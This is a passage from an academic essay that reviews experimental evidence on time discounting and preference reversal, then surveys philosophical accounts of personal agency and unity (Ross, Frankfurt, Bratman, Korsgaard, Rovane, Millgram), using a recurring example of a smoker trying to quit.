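The curve in the example is far steeper than those economists have measured with money in the general population. In *Discounting Behavior*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) studied 413 adults from across Denmark in 2009. Participants chose between a smaller sum, either 1,500 or 3,000 kroner (about $300 or $600), and a larger sum paid between two weeks and a year later. The earlier payment was immediate for about half the participants and 30 days away for the rest. One choice, picked at random, was paid for real.

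The participants also chose between lotteries, and Andersen and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much utility the participants got from extra money. The estimate matters because 10% more money may bring much less than 10% more utility. If utility rises with the square root of money, for instance, the gain is only 4.9%. Someone who is indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,300 in a year then discounts utility by 4.9% a year, although she seems to discount money by 10%.

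After this correction, the average discount rate was about 9% a year. At that rate, £100 in six days is worth £99.86 today. Andersen and colleagues found no sign of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. When they fitted a hyperbolic curve, the annual rate fell only from 9.25% for a delay of one day to 8.85% for a delay of a year. They had expected a much larger decline, and checked whether the correction for utility had hidden it. Without the correction, the average rate doubled to 18% but still did not decline significantly with delay. Danish students discounted short delays more steeply than other adults, but their rate did not decline significantly either.

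Results from an earlier Danish sample, from 2003, were more mixed. A model that allowed for both types of discounting attributed 72% of choices to an exponential curve and 28% to a hyperbolic one. On the hyperbolic curve, the annual discount rate fell from about 50% for a three-month delay to 20% for a one-year delay. These percentages are shares of choices, not people, so one person could have made both kinds.

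All these results come from asking people about different delays on a single occasion. To find out whether anyone's preference reverses, researchers have to ask the same person again later. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, retested 182 of the 413 Danes in 2010. Discounting was close to exponential on average in both years, but the average rate fell from 10.9% to 7.5%. Even ignoring small changes, Harrison and colleagues estimate that only 31.5% of Danish adults were consistent over time.

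Their example shows how this differs from temptation. A person with the average 2009 discount rate prefers 1,000 kroner in one year to 1,100 in two, because the sums are worth 903.5 and 896.2 kroner to her today. Six months later, with the 2010 rate, the values are 953.9 and 976.1, and she prefers the larger sum. She has become more patient as the smaller reward has drawn near, which is the opposite of what a hyperbolic curve predicts. Her preference reversed because her discount rate changed, and her income or expectations may have changed in the meantime, so the 31.5% result is weaker evidence of an unstable ordering than it appears. The result also depends on the model of risk. When Harrison and colleagues analysed the lottery choices with standard expected utility theory, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that people were consistent on average.

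Harrison and colleagues also review smaller studies that returned to the same people. Among farming households in Nigeria, 57% made consistent choices over time. In Mali, 70–76% of household heads discounted at a constant rate in any given week. However, a study of people on low to moderate incomes in Boston found that discount rates varied with delay. A nearby sum of money therefore seems to cause reversals in some people, but far from all.

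Money may be the wrong reward to test, however. A person who receives 3,000 kroner today doesn't have to spend it today, whereas the drinker's temptation is to drink this afternoon. In an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues, students divided 50 tedious computer tasks between an earlier and a later date, then divided them again a week later, when the earlier date arrived. They showed more bias towards the present with work than with money. Reviews of experiments with food and effort also report steeper discounting and more departures from a constant rate. The experiments with work have a weakness too, because a student who does more tasks today can make up for it by resting as soon as the session is over.

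## Whether people are agents only by extension

A smoker resolves on Sunday to quit, but on Wednesday she accepts a cigarette from a friend and lights it. A hyperbolic discount curve can fit this reversal, and Ainslie's bargaining interests can explain it. Accepting both accounts still doesn't settle who lit the cigarette, or whether the wish to quit was hers in a way that the wish to smoke was not. Philosophers usually approach these questions by describing a fully unified person and asking how far the smoker falls short. Ross thinks this is the wrong starting point because a person isn't a typical agent.

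### Insects as the prototype

Ross proposed in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) that the prototype of an agent, the clear case by which we judge others, should be a simple system that pursues goals and responds to feedback, such as an insect, rather than a competent adult. People would then be agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are. He developed the idea in his book *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005). *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* (Ross 2006) gives a shorter version of the argument, which we can set out in steps.

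1. Modern economic theory counts as an agent anything whose behaviour fits a few axioms of consistency. It makes no reference to bodies and leaves open how long an agent lasts.
2. An insect's preferences do not seem to reverse in the course of its life, so one such agent matches one whole insect fairly neatly.
3. A person's preferences do change and reverse, so no single agent of this kind matches a whole person for life.
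4. The prototype of a concept should be a case that it fits without such complications.
5. Insects are therefore the prototype of an agent, and people are agents in the looser way that countries and firms are.

Critics such as Amartya Sen and John Davis want economists to reform their theory because its agents differ so much from human beings. Ross replies that the difference should surprise nobody, and borrows a comparison with income. A salary is a sum that somebody receives, whereas economists define a person's income as the most she could have spent in a year and still been as wealthy at the end as at the beginning. Economists don't give up this concept because it differs from a salary. Similarly, an economic agent is an abstraction, so Ross doesn't think its difference from a person is a reason to reform the theory.

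The definition sets no minimum lifespan, so anything that pursues consistent goals for a while is an agent for that while. Ross says that a human being can become a new agent whenever her preferences change. The smoker therefore matches an agent on Sunday that prefers abstaining and a different agent on Wednesday that prefers smoking, neither of which is the whole woman.

Ross also has a more familiar answer, that a person is "a set of basically compatible long-range interests" that has won over enough short-range interests to remain stable. Davis (2007), in *Review of Economic Theory and Cognitive Science by Don Ross*, quotes this as the book's central thesis. On this description, a short-range interest lit the cigarette, and the coalition of interests that makes the smoker the person she is lost control for an evening. The comparison with countries fits this well, since we can say what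 a country wants, and even hold it to a treaty, although a change of government may reverse its policy.

### Whether an inconsistent system can have goals

An obvious reply is that people are inconsistent agents. Ross accepts that economists can handle limited, local contradictions in a system's choices. But if its goals contradict each other throughout its behaviour, he asks how anyone could have evidence that it is pursuing goals at all. Suppose somebody buys cigarettes and throws them away, saves money and burns it, and makes friends and insults them, all with no pattern. We could credit her with almost any goal, but half of what she did would count against it. Ross thinks anyone who still calls her an agent has assumed that a human organism must be one.

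Ross's reply is convincing for a creature like this, but few people resemble it. The Dutch adults who took the budget test contradicted themselves, but mostly to a limited extent. The smoker contradicts herself about cigarettes but still goes to work, pays her rent and looks after her children. By Ross's own standard, she looks like an agent who is inconsistent only about cigarettes.

Most of the apparent inconsistency in a person's life also comes from changes in preference, not contradictions. Someone who loved sweets at six and prefers olives at forty has never pursued incompatible goals. Ross needs a separate reason to divide her into successive agents, and the economic definition provides one only if it requires an agent's preferences to stay fixed. The definition also sets no limit on how finely we may divide her. A single choice can't contradict itself, so with enough short-lived agents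 we could explain any series of choices, just as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler could with enough preference orderings. The division is informative only if we have evidence besides the choices for when one agent replaces another.

### Selves as stories

Ross argues that selves make people stable enough to deal with one another, and does not conclude that they are illusions. He criticises models of social behaviour that give selves no causal role. Following Dennett and the psychologist Jerome Bruner, Ross takes a self to be a narrated structure that makes an individual more predictable to herself and to others. It resembles a character in a novel, whose behaviour we can predict in more and more situations as the story goes on. Nobody is born with such a self, and parents, friends and strangers all help to create it.

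People need such stories because they have to coordinate. To make plans with someone, we have to know roughly what she will do, but human brains and societies are too complicated for people to take even their own behaviour for granted. She therefore has to act in ways that make her predictable. Her dealings with one person also affect her dealings with others, because friends who watch her bargain with a stranger will infer how she might treat them. Other people reward stability, and they punish or avoid those who lack it. As her self becomes more stable, she can send clearer signals, but she loses flexibility. Ross describes a mid-life crisis as an attempt to discard part of a self that turns out to be connected to parts the person wanted to keep.

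Perfect consistency is not the aim, because readers find a totally consistent character one-dimensional, and we call a totally consistent person boring or obsessive. An occasional surprise is attractive because it comes against a background of stability.

Suppose the smoker told her friends and colleagues on Sunday that she had quit. They congratulate her, stop offering her cigarettes and may wonder about her other promises if she gives in. On this account, her preference for quitting doesn't exist only in her brain, because other people's expectations help to sustain it. The friend who offers her a cigarette, by contrast, is still treating her as a smoker.

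Ross argues that becoming a person brings a new agent into existence, rather than just adding a story to an agent that was already there. Infants are much alike, but culture leads them to want very different things, many of which an infant could not want, and in economic theory a new utility function means a new agent. The process continues in adult life. In his example, a photographer from Texas drives into a Maasai herder's cow. Neither man knows the other's preferences, so they don't know what they could bargain over. They relieve the tension by watching the herder's Monty Python recordings, which the photographer learns to enjoy. Strictly speaking, the agents who settle the cost of the cow and the car are not the ones who began the discussion, though the earlier agents cared how the later ones would fare.

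This way of counting is strange, but it helps separate people from their brains. Ross discusses evidence that activity in the nucleus accumbens predicts which investors will abandon a portfolio too soon after a run of losses. An investor who knew her brain was cautious could rely more on a computer model, so she need not invest cautiously. The valuation processes described in earlier sections would then influence what a person does without determining what she is like.

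*Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology* (Ross, 2022) describes two philosophical positions open to experimental psychologists. According to the first, minds are socially shaped structures that in people mainly take the form of personal narratives, which people display and use to influence each other. According to the second, "mind" is not a sound scientific concept, and researchers should study the neurobiology of behaviour instead. Someone who took the second position could explain every movement of the smoker's hand and think there was nothing more to ask about whose preference it expressed.

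### Where the argument is weak

Ross's ranking of insects above people follows from choosing consistency as the criterion of agency. If we choose acting for reasons instead, an adult who deliberates is the prototype, and an insect is an agent only by extension. Davis similarly objects to Ross's treatment of the parts of a person as agents. Saying that these parts are agents because they have utility functions begs the question, since Ross defines an agent as something that has a utility function.

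Ross defends his criterion by arguing that choosers with cyclic preferences would lose everything to money pumps and disappear from the market, and that agents need the kind of stability a system maintains by detecting and correcting errors, as a thermostat does. Davis answers that something could follow ruinous principles for a long time and plausibly act as an agent until they ruined it. He adds that fixed preferences are not the same as error correction. A utility function gives the same ranking whatever happens around it and does not detect or correct errors. This second point shows a difference between Ross's papers, since the 2002 prototype is a system governed by feedback but the 2006 definition mentions only consistency.

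Ross can still defend his definition as useful. If it helps economists predict prices and purchases better, they have reason to keep it. But then the claim that people are agents only by extension is about the concept of an agent in economics, and a judge or a philosopher could reasonably use a different one.

The premise about insects is empirical and may be false. Some honeybees have shown intransitive preferences among flowers, and adding a decoy option changed the choices of lone ants. Insects also pursue different things at different stages of life. A caterpillar eats leaves, while the butterfly it becomes drinks nectar and looks for a mate. We can fit one utility function to the insect's whole life by including its stage of development in the description of each option. But then we could also include a person's age, or the time since she last smoked, and her behavior might match that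 of a single agent throughout her life too.

Davis also asks why people should not be agents if countries can be. Ross's conclusion already allows this, because it counts people as agents in the same extended sense. A more serious problem for Ross is why social life should unsettle a whole person's preferences but not those of her parts. A short-range interest in smoking may weaken when smoking goes out of fashion, and Davis notes that functions can move from one area of the brain to another and change in the process. If these parts are no more stable than the whole person, they are no better candidates for agency than she is.

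More broadly, Davis wants an explanation of what makes someone one individual. In *Neuroeconomics: Constructing Identity* (2010), he points out that putting one body in a scanner doesn't ensure that the body contains one agent. We can't define an individual as the owner of her preferences either, because we would first have to know which preferences were hers. He credits Ross with avoiding this circularity. On Ross's account, the parts of one body coordinate mainly with each other because they survive or die together, and they form a single individual partly through dealing with other individuals.

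An account of the person still has to include enough of society to explain what unifies her parts, but not so much that it can't distinguish her from her group. Davis suggests that a person's unity may be an ability to move among her social roles. The smoker might be a parent at breakfast, a colleague at noon and a regular outside a bar at night, and she would be one individual to the extent that she could manage the changes between these roles.

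James Grayot, a philosopher of economics, raises doubts about the selves themselves. *The Quasi-Economic Agency of Human Selves* (Grayot 2017) examines the different roles they play in Ross's theory. One reason to call their agency "quasi-economic" is that a narrated self helps people to follow public norms and can tolerate some inconsistency, whereas Ross's economic agent is defined by consistency alone. *From selves to systems* (Grayot 2019) argues that models with several agents inside one person are ambiguous both in their concepts and in what they take to exist. If we say that the smoker's "short-range self" wanted the cigarette, we might mean a pattern in her choices, a circuit in her brain or a character in the story she tells, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

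### Endorsing a desire

Ross thinks a person's unity comes largely from outside her, but other philosophers think she has to produce it herself. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) describes the picture these philosophers share, of someone who has worked her goals and judgments into one consistent pattern and acts accordingly. They disagree about what unifies those goals and judgments.

Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own when she endorses it. A smoker who is trying to quit has two first-order desires, one to smoke and one to abstain. She also has a second-order desire, which is that the desire to abstain be the one that moves her to act. When she lights up, she is moved by a desire she has disowned. On this view she has both desires, but only the desire to abstain is her own. Frankfurt described an unwilling drug addict in these terms in 1971, and said that the addict could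 intelligibly claim that a force other than his own had moved him.

This unity can fail because an endorsed desire loses, as it did on Wednesday, or because the endorsement itself is divided. A smoker who also admires the careless person she was at twenty may want the craving to win. She might appeal to a third-order desire to decide between her two second-order ones, but the same doubt arises about that desire. Frankfurt later proposed that the series can stop when a person is satisfied, meaning that she has no tendency to change her state of mind. But a person might also lack that tendency because she has never thought about it.

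Millgram asks why we distinguish between really wanting something and merely having a desire for it. If we do so to settle what we can hold people responsible for, other people must be able to check which of the two applies. When someone apologises for a rude remark by blaming the drink, her excuse can affect how others treat her, but they can't inspect a hierarchy of desires in her mind.

### Plans that govern other motives

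Bratman replaces endorsement with planning. On his view, a plan is stable because a person who has adopted it needs a special reason to reconsider it. A policy is a plan for an open-ended class of situations, and some policies govern the person's other motives by setting how much weight they get in deliberation. Millgram compares these to the rules of a hiring committee that gives great weight to a candidate's specialism and none to seniority. If the smoker's policy is to give cravings no weight, she identifies with quitting because of this policy, as long as it usually affects what she does and doesn't conflict with her other governing policies.

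Bratman thinks such policies can settle what a person really wants because they help make her the same person over time. The smoker refuses a cigarette in March because of something she decided in January, and expects her refusal to matter in June. When she took the cigarette and found a lighter on Wednesday, she acted intentionally but didn't govern herself. The craving wasn't a special reason to reconsider, because she had made the policy to deal with cravings.

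Policies can fail by conflicting, by having no effect or by becoming useless. Millgram doubts that many people have a consistent set. Children pick up policies from their parents, television and friends, and there is no reason to expect these to be consistent. If the child has to reconcile them first, Bratman's account relies on the unified agent it was supposed to explain.

Millgram also questions whether the attitudes that hold a person together necessarily represent what she really wants. A police force may help hold a state together, but what the police endorse is not necessarily what the state endorses. He imagines himself working out, year after year, how he would respond to fundraisers if he were rich. The fantasy is stable, conflicts with none of his other policies and connects his present to his past, yet he knows it isn't what he really wants.

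Millgram's larger objection is that people can't plan for what they can't foresee. On his account, human beings become highly specialised for one way of life and then sometimes have to leave it for another. He imagines a German philosophy professor in the 1930s whose policies are to trust his old supervisor, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. The Nazis then bar him from academic work because he is Jewish, his supervisor tells him not to take it so seriously, and the rumours concern what is happening to other Jews. His policies had kept his working life coherent, but he now has to act without them. A theory based only on policies would leave out what may be the most important decision of his life.

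### Acting as one

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes unity a condition of action. She argued in 1989 that a person has to unify her motives because she has only one body to act with. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she added that a movement is an action only if we can attribute it to the person as a whole, and not to some force inside her. If the smoker simply did whatever her strongest impulse favoured, nothing would distinguish her from her impulses. Acting on principles that she could also apply on other occasions makes her someone who chooses. Korsgaard compares this to the way a constitution turns a crowd of citizens into a state that can act.

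The smoker's case seems to pose a problem for Korsgaard, because if action requires unity, either the smoker was unified when she lit up or she did not act. Korsgaard answers that unity comes in degrees. The smoker did act, but as a badly constituted agent, perhaps on the principle of following whichever desire is strongest. She made the preference her own by acting on it. Every action therefore requires some unity, even if that unity is defective.

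Korsgaard's first premise recalls Sherrington's final common path, and her argument has a similar gap. A creature with one body needs something to settle which movement comes next, but a reflex or a hormone can do that without any principle. She thinks reflective creatures are different because they can step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it. That is plausible for the smoker, who had time to think, but the fact that people can ask this question doesn't show that they answer it every time they act.

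*Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) describes a related charge of equivocation against Korsgaard and others who derive norms from the nature of agency. Agency may be unavoidable in a broad sense, since anyone who wonders what to do is already an agent. But critics say the norms follow only from a narrower, optional kind. David Enoch makes this point using the word "shmagent" for something that does much of what an agent does but lacks the aim that is supposed to define agency. The smoker could ask why she should care about being well constituted if she can get through the week as a shmagent.

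### Agents of other sizes

Frankfurt, Bratman and Korsgaard mostly assume that each human being contains one agent. Carol Rovane rejects this in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998). For her, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity within some set of thoughts and actions. Achieving that unity involves resolving contradictions, ranking preferences and reaching conclusions that take everything into account. People make such commitments for the sake of projects that need them. A research team might deliberate so closely that it is one agent. A human being might contain two agents if they led two separate lives and never considered the reasons from one when making decisions in the other.

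Like Ross, Rovane doesn't tie agents to bodies, but she requires a commitment to consistency rather than consistency itself. If on Thursday the smoker regrets the cigarette, works out why she gave in and throws the rest of the packet away, she is treating the contradiction as a problem for her to solve, which is evidence of one agent even though her choices conflict. Ross asks how an inconsistent system could show that it has goals. It may do so by trying to repair its inconsistencies, as the smoker does. Ross could say that throwing the packet away is only another choice for a utility function to fit, but the function alone wouldn't explain why that choice followed the lapse.

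A craving doesn't deliberate, so Rovane has no reason to count it as a second agent. But if the smoker and her husband decided together to quit, and weighed their reasons together, the resolution might belong to an agent made up of them both. Smoking on Wednesday would then be a failure within the couple as well as within her. If the commitment to weighing reasons together lapses, and nobody is still trying to reconcile the reasons for quitting with the reasons for smoking, there may be no single agent who has both.

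### Whether agency is one kind of thing

Millgram suspects that these philosophers are looking for something that doesn't exist. Walden discusses Millgram's 2010 proposal that "agent" may be a word like "game", which covers many activities with no feature common to them all. Millgram's evidence is that every interesting claim about what all actions share seems to have exceptions. Walden objects that past failures can't establish that there is no common feature, because someone may yet find it. And if agents are so varied, failing to find it in some of them is poor evidence about the rest.

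Walden takes another of Millgram's arguments more seriously. Computer scientists invented different styles of programming to solve different problems, and it would be silly to argue about which style is necessary for something to be a program. If theories of action describe different ways of controlling behaviour, it may be equally silly to ask which one every action must involve. Walden concludes instead that people will continue to dispute what agency is, as they dispute what art is.

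Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, concentrates on one aspect of agency, which he calls determination: staying on course despite obstacles, interruptions and apparently good reasons to stop. No design for an agent achieves this in every environment. Someone driven by goals is lost when her goals become irrelevant, like a social climber after a revolution abolishes the nobility. A planner does well where other people's plans provide a stable background, but badly in a failed state or in poverty so severe that any unexpected expense upsets her plans. Someone who does more of whatever is going well can find new goals when the old ones fail, but a drug that acts directly on her feelings of success can trap her. Millgram lists nicotine among such drugs, and says that agents guided only by plans or goals are immune to this trap.

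The smoker uses more than one of these designs. Her resolution is a plan, while years of feedback from nicotine produced her craving. On this view, she lit the cigarette, but her agency failed with respect to quitting when she was with someone who had cigarettes to share. At home she might have kept to her plan for months. Millgram would not compare her with an ideal agent that stayed on course in every environment. Such an agent would have to keep changing its design, and he doubts that we understand what would make its purpose the same throughout. If no single design can serve as the standard for the others, Ross's objection to treating people as the prototype also applies to treating insects as the prototype.

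### A relapse and a change of mind

The views differ more clearly if we change what happened on Wednesday. Suppose the smoker was deep in conversation, took a cigarette without thinking and noticed it only when it was lit. Frankfurt and Bratman could say that the smoking was hardly her doing, and Korsgaard could doubt that it was an action at all. Ross could still count it as a choice by some short-lived agent, because his definition doesn't require anyone to be aware of choosing.

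Suppose instead that she reconsidered on Wednesday afternoon. She had no new information about her health, but concluded that she had made the resolution only to please her husband and that she would rather smoke. She lit up that evening without regret. On Thursday a friend argued her out of it, and she stopped again. She abstained, smoked and abstained again, as in an ordinary relapse. If consistency is the only criterion, the two cases are the same, and in both one agent briefly replaced another. Frankfurt and Bratman can distinguish them, because here she endorsed the smoking and gave up her policy before she acted.

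The distinction seems real, which is a reason to doubt that consistency alone determines whose preference it was. But the smoker may not be able to draw it reliably in her own case, because someone who badly wants a cigarette can easily persuade herself that she has changed her mind. Ross's account of narrated selves points to evidence that other people can use, since a change of mind would alter what she tells them. If she announces on Wednesday that she has decided to keep smoking, her friends will stop expecting her to refuse. If she smokes behind the building and comes back chewing mint, she still wants them to believe that she has quit.
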